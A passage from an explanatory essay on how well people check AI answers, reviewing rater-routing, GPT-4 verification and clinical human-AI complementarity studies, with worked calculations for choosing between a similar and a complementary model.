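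With help from this evidence, the routed team was right 91.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues compare this with 89.3% for routing without help, but those unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, and raters improved with practice. In the last round, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, and routing without help reached 90.3%, so part of the two-point gain could be due to practice. By then the evidence no longer helped raters significantly, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The design that works best for new raters may therefore work badly for them after a few months.

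Giving people more time to check a model's answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants rated how likely each of two answers was, saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also got research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

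The group with the research questions got 73% right and the other group got 74%, so neither did better than someone who accepted every answer from the model. Participants were more confident in the model's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when research turns up no contradiction. Suppose research contradicts 30% of the model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. A person who starts out 75% sure and finds no contradiction should then be 80% sure. This will happen for 70% of the wrong answers, but for the other 30%, confidence should fall to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to about 66%. More generally, people who weigh evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers, at least when confidence is measured as log odds, as it was here, but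 the participants became more confident in them.

Participants' comments suggest why. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and concluded that it must be right. Finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search would probably have exposed any mistake. Experts judged that just 39% of the model's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants' confidence still rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so they were not completely misled.

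Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual-knowledge questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model got more answers right. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This works while people can answer questions that the model can't, but it involves no checking of the model's answers, and its advantage disappears as the model becomes able to answer those questions too.

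### When a team does better than both of its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a person with a model's advice is more accurate than both the person and the model. If people keep their answer whenever the model agrees, two conditions have to hold:

- People switch from a wrong answer to a right one more often than from a right answer to a wrong one. Otherwise they would do at least as well without the model.
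- People who reject the model's advice are right to do so more often than not. Otherwise the model would do at least as well without them.

Using c and w for the uptake of right and wrong opposing advice, as in the 100-case example, let M be the number of cases where only the model is right and P the number where only the person is right. The conditions are then:

team beats the person: M × c > P × w

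team beats the model: P × (1 − w) > M × (1 − c)

With the similar model from that example, P is 0, so the second condition can never hold.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then decided. Their paper gives the number of decisions of each type, so we can calculate the uptake rates.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Uptake, AI right (arithmetic) | Uptake, AI wrong (arithmetic) |
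| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

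The team did better than both the doctors and the AI in only the last three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the second condition failed.

The paper calls this a "dominance trap" and suggests that a much better AI can discourage doctors from correcting it, but the counts show under-reliance. In those four studies, doctors rejected between 59% and 84% of the AI's opposing advice when it was right and accepted no more than 15% of it when it was wrong. In the study of bleeding, when they overruled the AI, they kept a right answer 410 times and a wrong one 649 times. Encouraging those doctors to be more sceptical would probably have made their under-reliance worse.

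A more accurate AI makes the second condition harder to meet, because M grows and P shrinks. In the study of bleeding, only the AI was right in 1,025 cases and only the doctors were right in 485. Had they accepted wrong advice at the same rate, the doctors would have needed to accept more than 60% of the right advice to beat the AI, but they accepted 37%. In the small-bowel study, doctors needed to accept about 37% and accepted 34%.

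The successes also need careful interpretation. In the colitis study, more than half of the gain came from doctors who changed an answer that the AI had just confirmed, usually to the right one. A second look at the images without AI might have produced the same improvement. The X-ray study had the largest gain but covered only 288 decisions about 12 images. That study and the colorectal study used real AI tools, while the other five used simulated ones. That may be a coincidence, but simulated mistakes may not occur on the same cases as a real tool's.

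Organisations can check these conditions with fairly little work. As long as people keep the answers that the model confirms, those cases add equally to the scores of the person, the model and the team, so organisations need the right answers only for the disagreements to compare the three. They still have to check some of the agreements to find out how often the model confirms a wrong answer.

### Choosing between a similar and a complementary model

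Suppose a clinic must choose between the two models from the 100-case example. The doctor is right 70% of the time and each model 80%. The table gives the expected team scores at several uptake rates, most of which come from experiments. The similar model is never wrong when it disagrees with the doctor, so its team's score depends only on how often the doctor takes its correct advice.

| Uptake of opposing advice | Similar model | Complementary model |
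| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% when right, 9% when wrong (knee MRI) | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| 50% whether right or wrong | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 47% for the similar model; 36% when right and 12% when wrong for the complementary one (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues) | 74.7 | 78.4 |
| 59% when right, 16% when wrong (face matching) | 75.9 | 84.5 |

The team does at least as well with the complementary model as with the similar one in every row, but it beats the 80 that either model would score alone only in the last row. The similar model is the better choice if the doctor trusts it much more. With 47% uptake for the similar model and the MRI rates for the complementary one, the team would score 74.7 with the similar model and 73.0 with the complementary one.

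The rates come from different tasks, so the clinic would need to measure its own. It should also account for the 20 wrong diagnoses that only the similar model would confirm.

The choice becomes clearer if the clinic sends the doctor only the cases where the model's confidence is low. Suppose each model has low confidence on 30 cases, including 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. The clinic accepts the model's answers on the other 70, of which 65 are right. With the complementary model, the doctor is right on all 15 cases the model gets wrong and on about 9 of the other 15, for a total of 89. With the similar model, the doctor gets those 15 cases wrong too and about 13 of the others right, for a total of 78, which is worse than the 80 the model gets right alone. A clinic that already has the similar model should send its low-confidence cases to a colleague whose mistakes differ from the model's.
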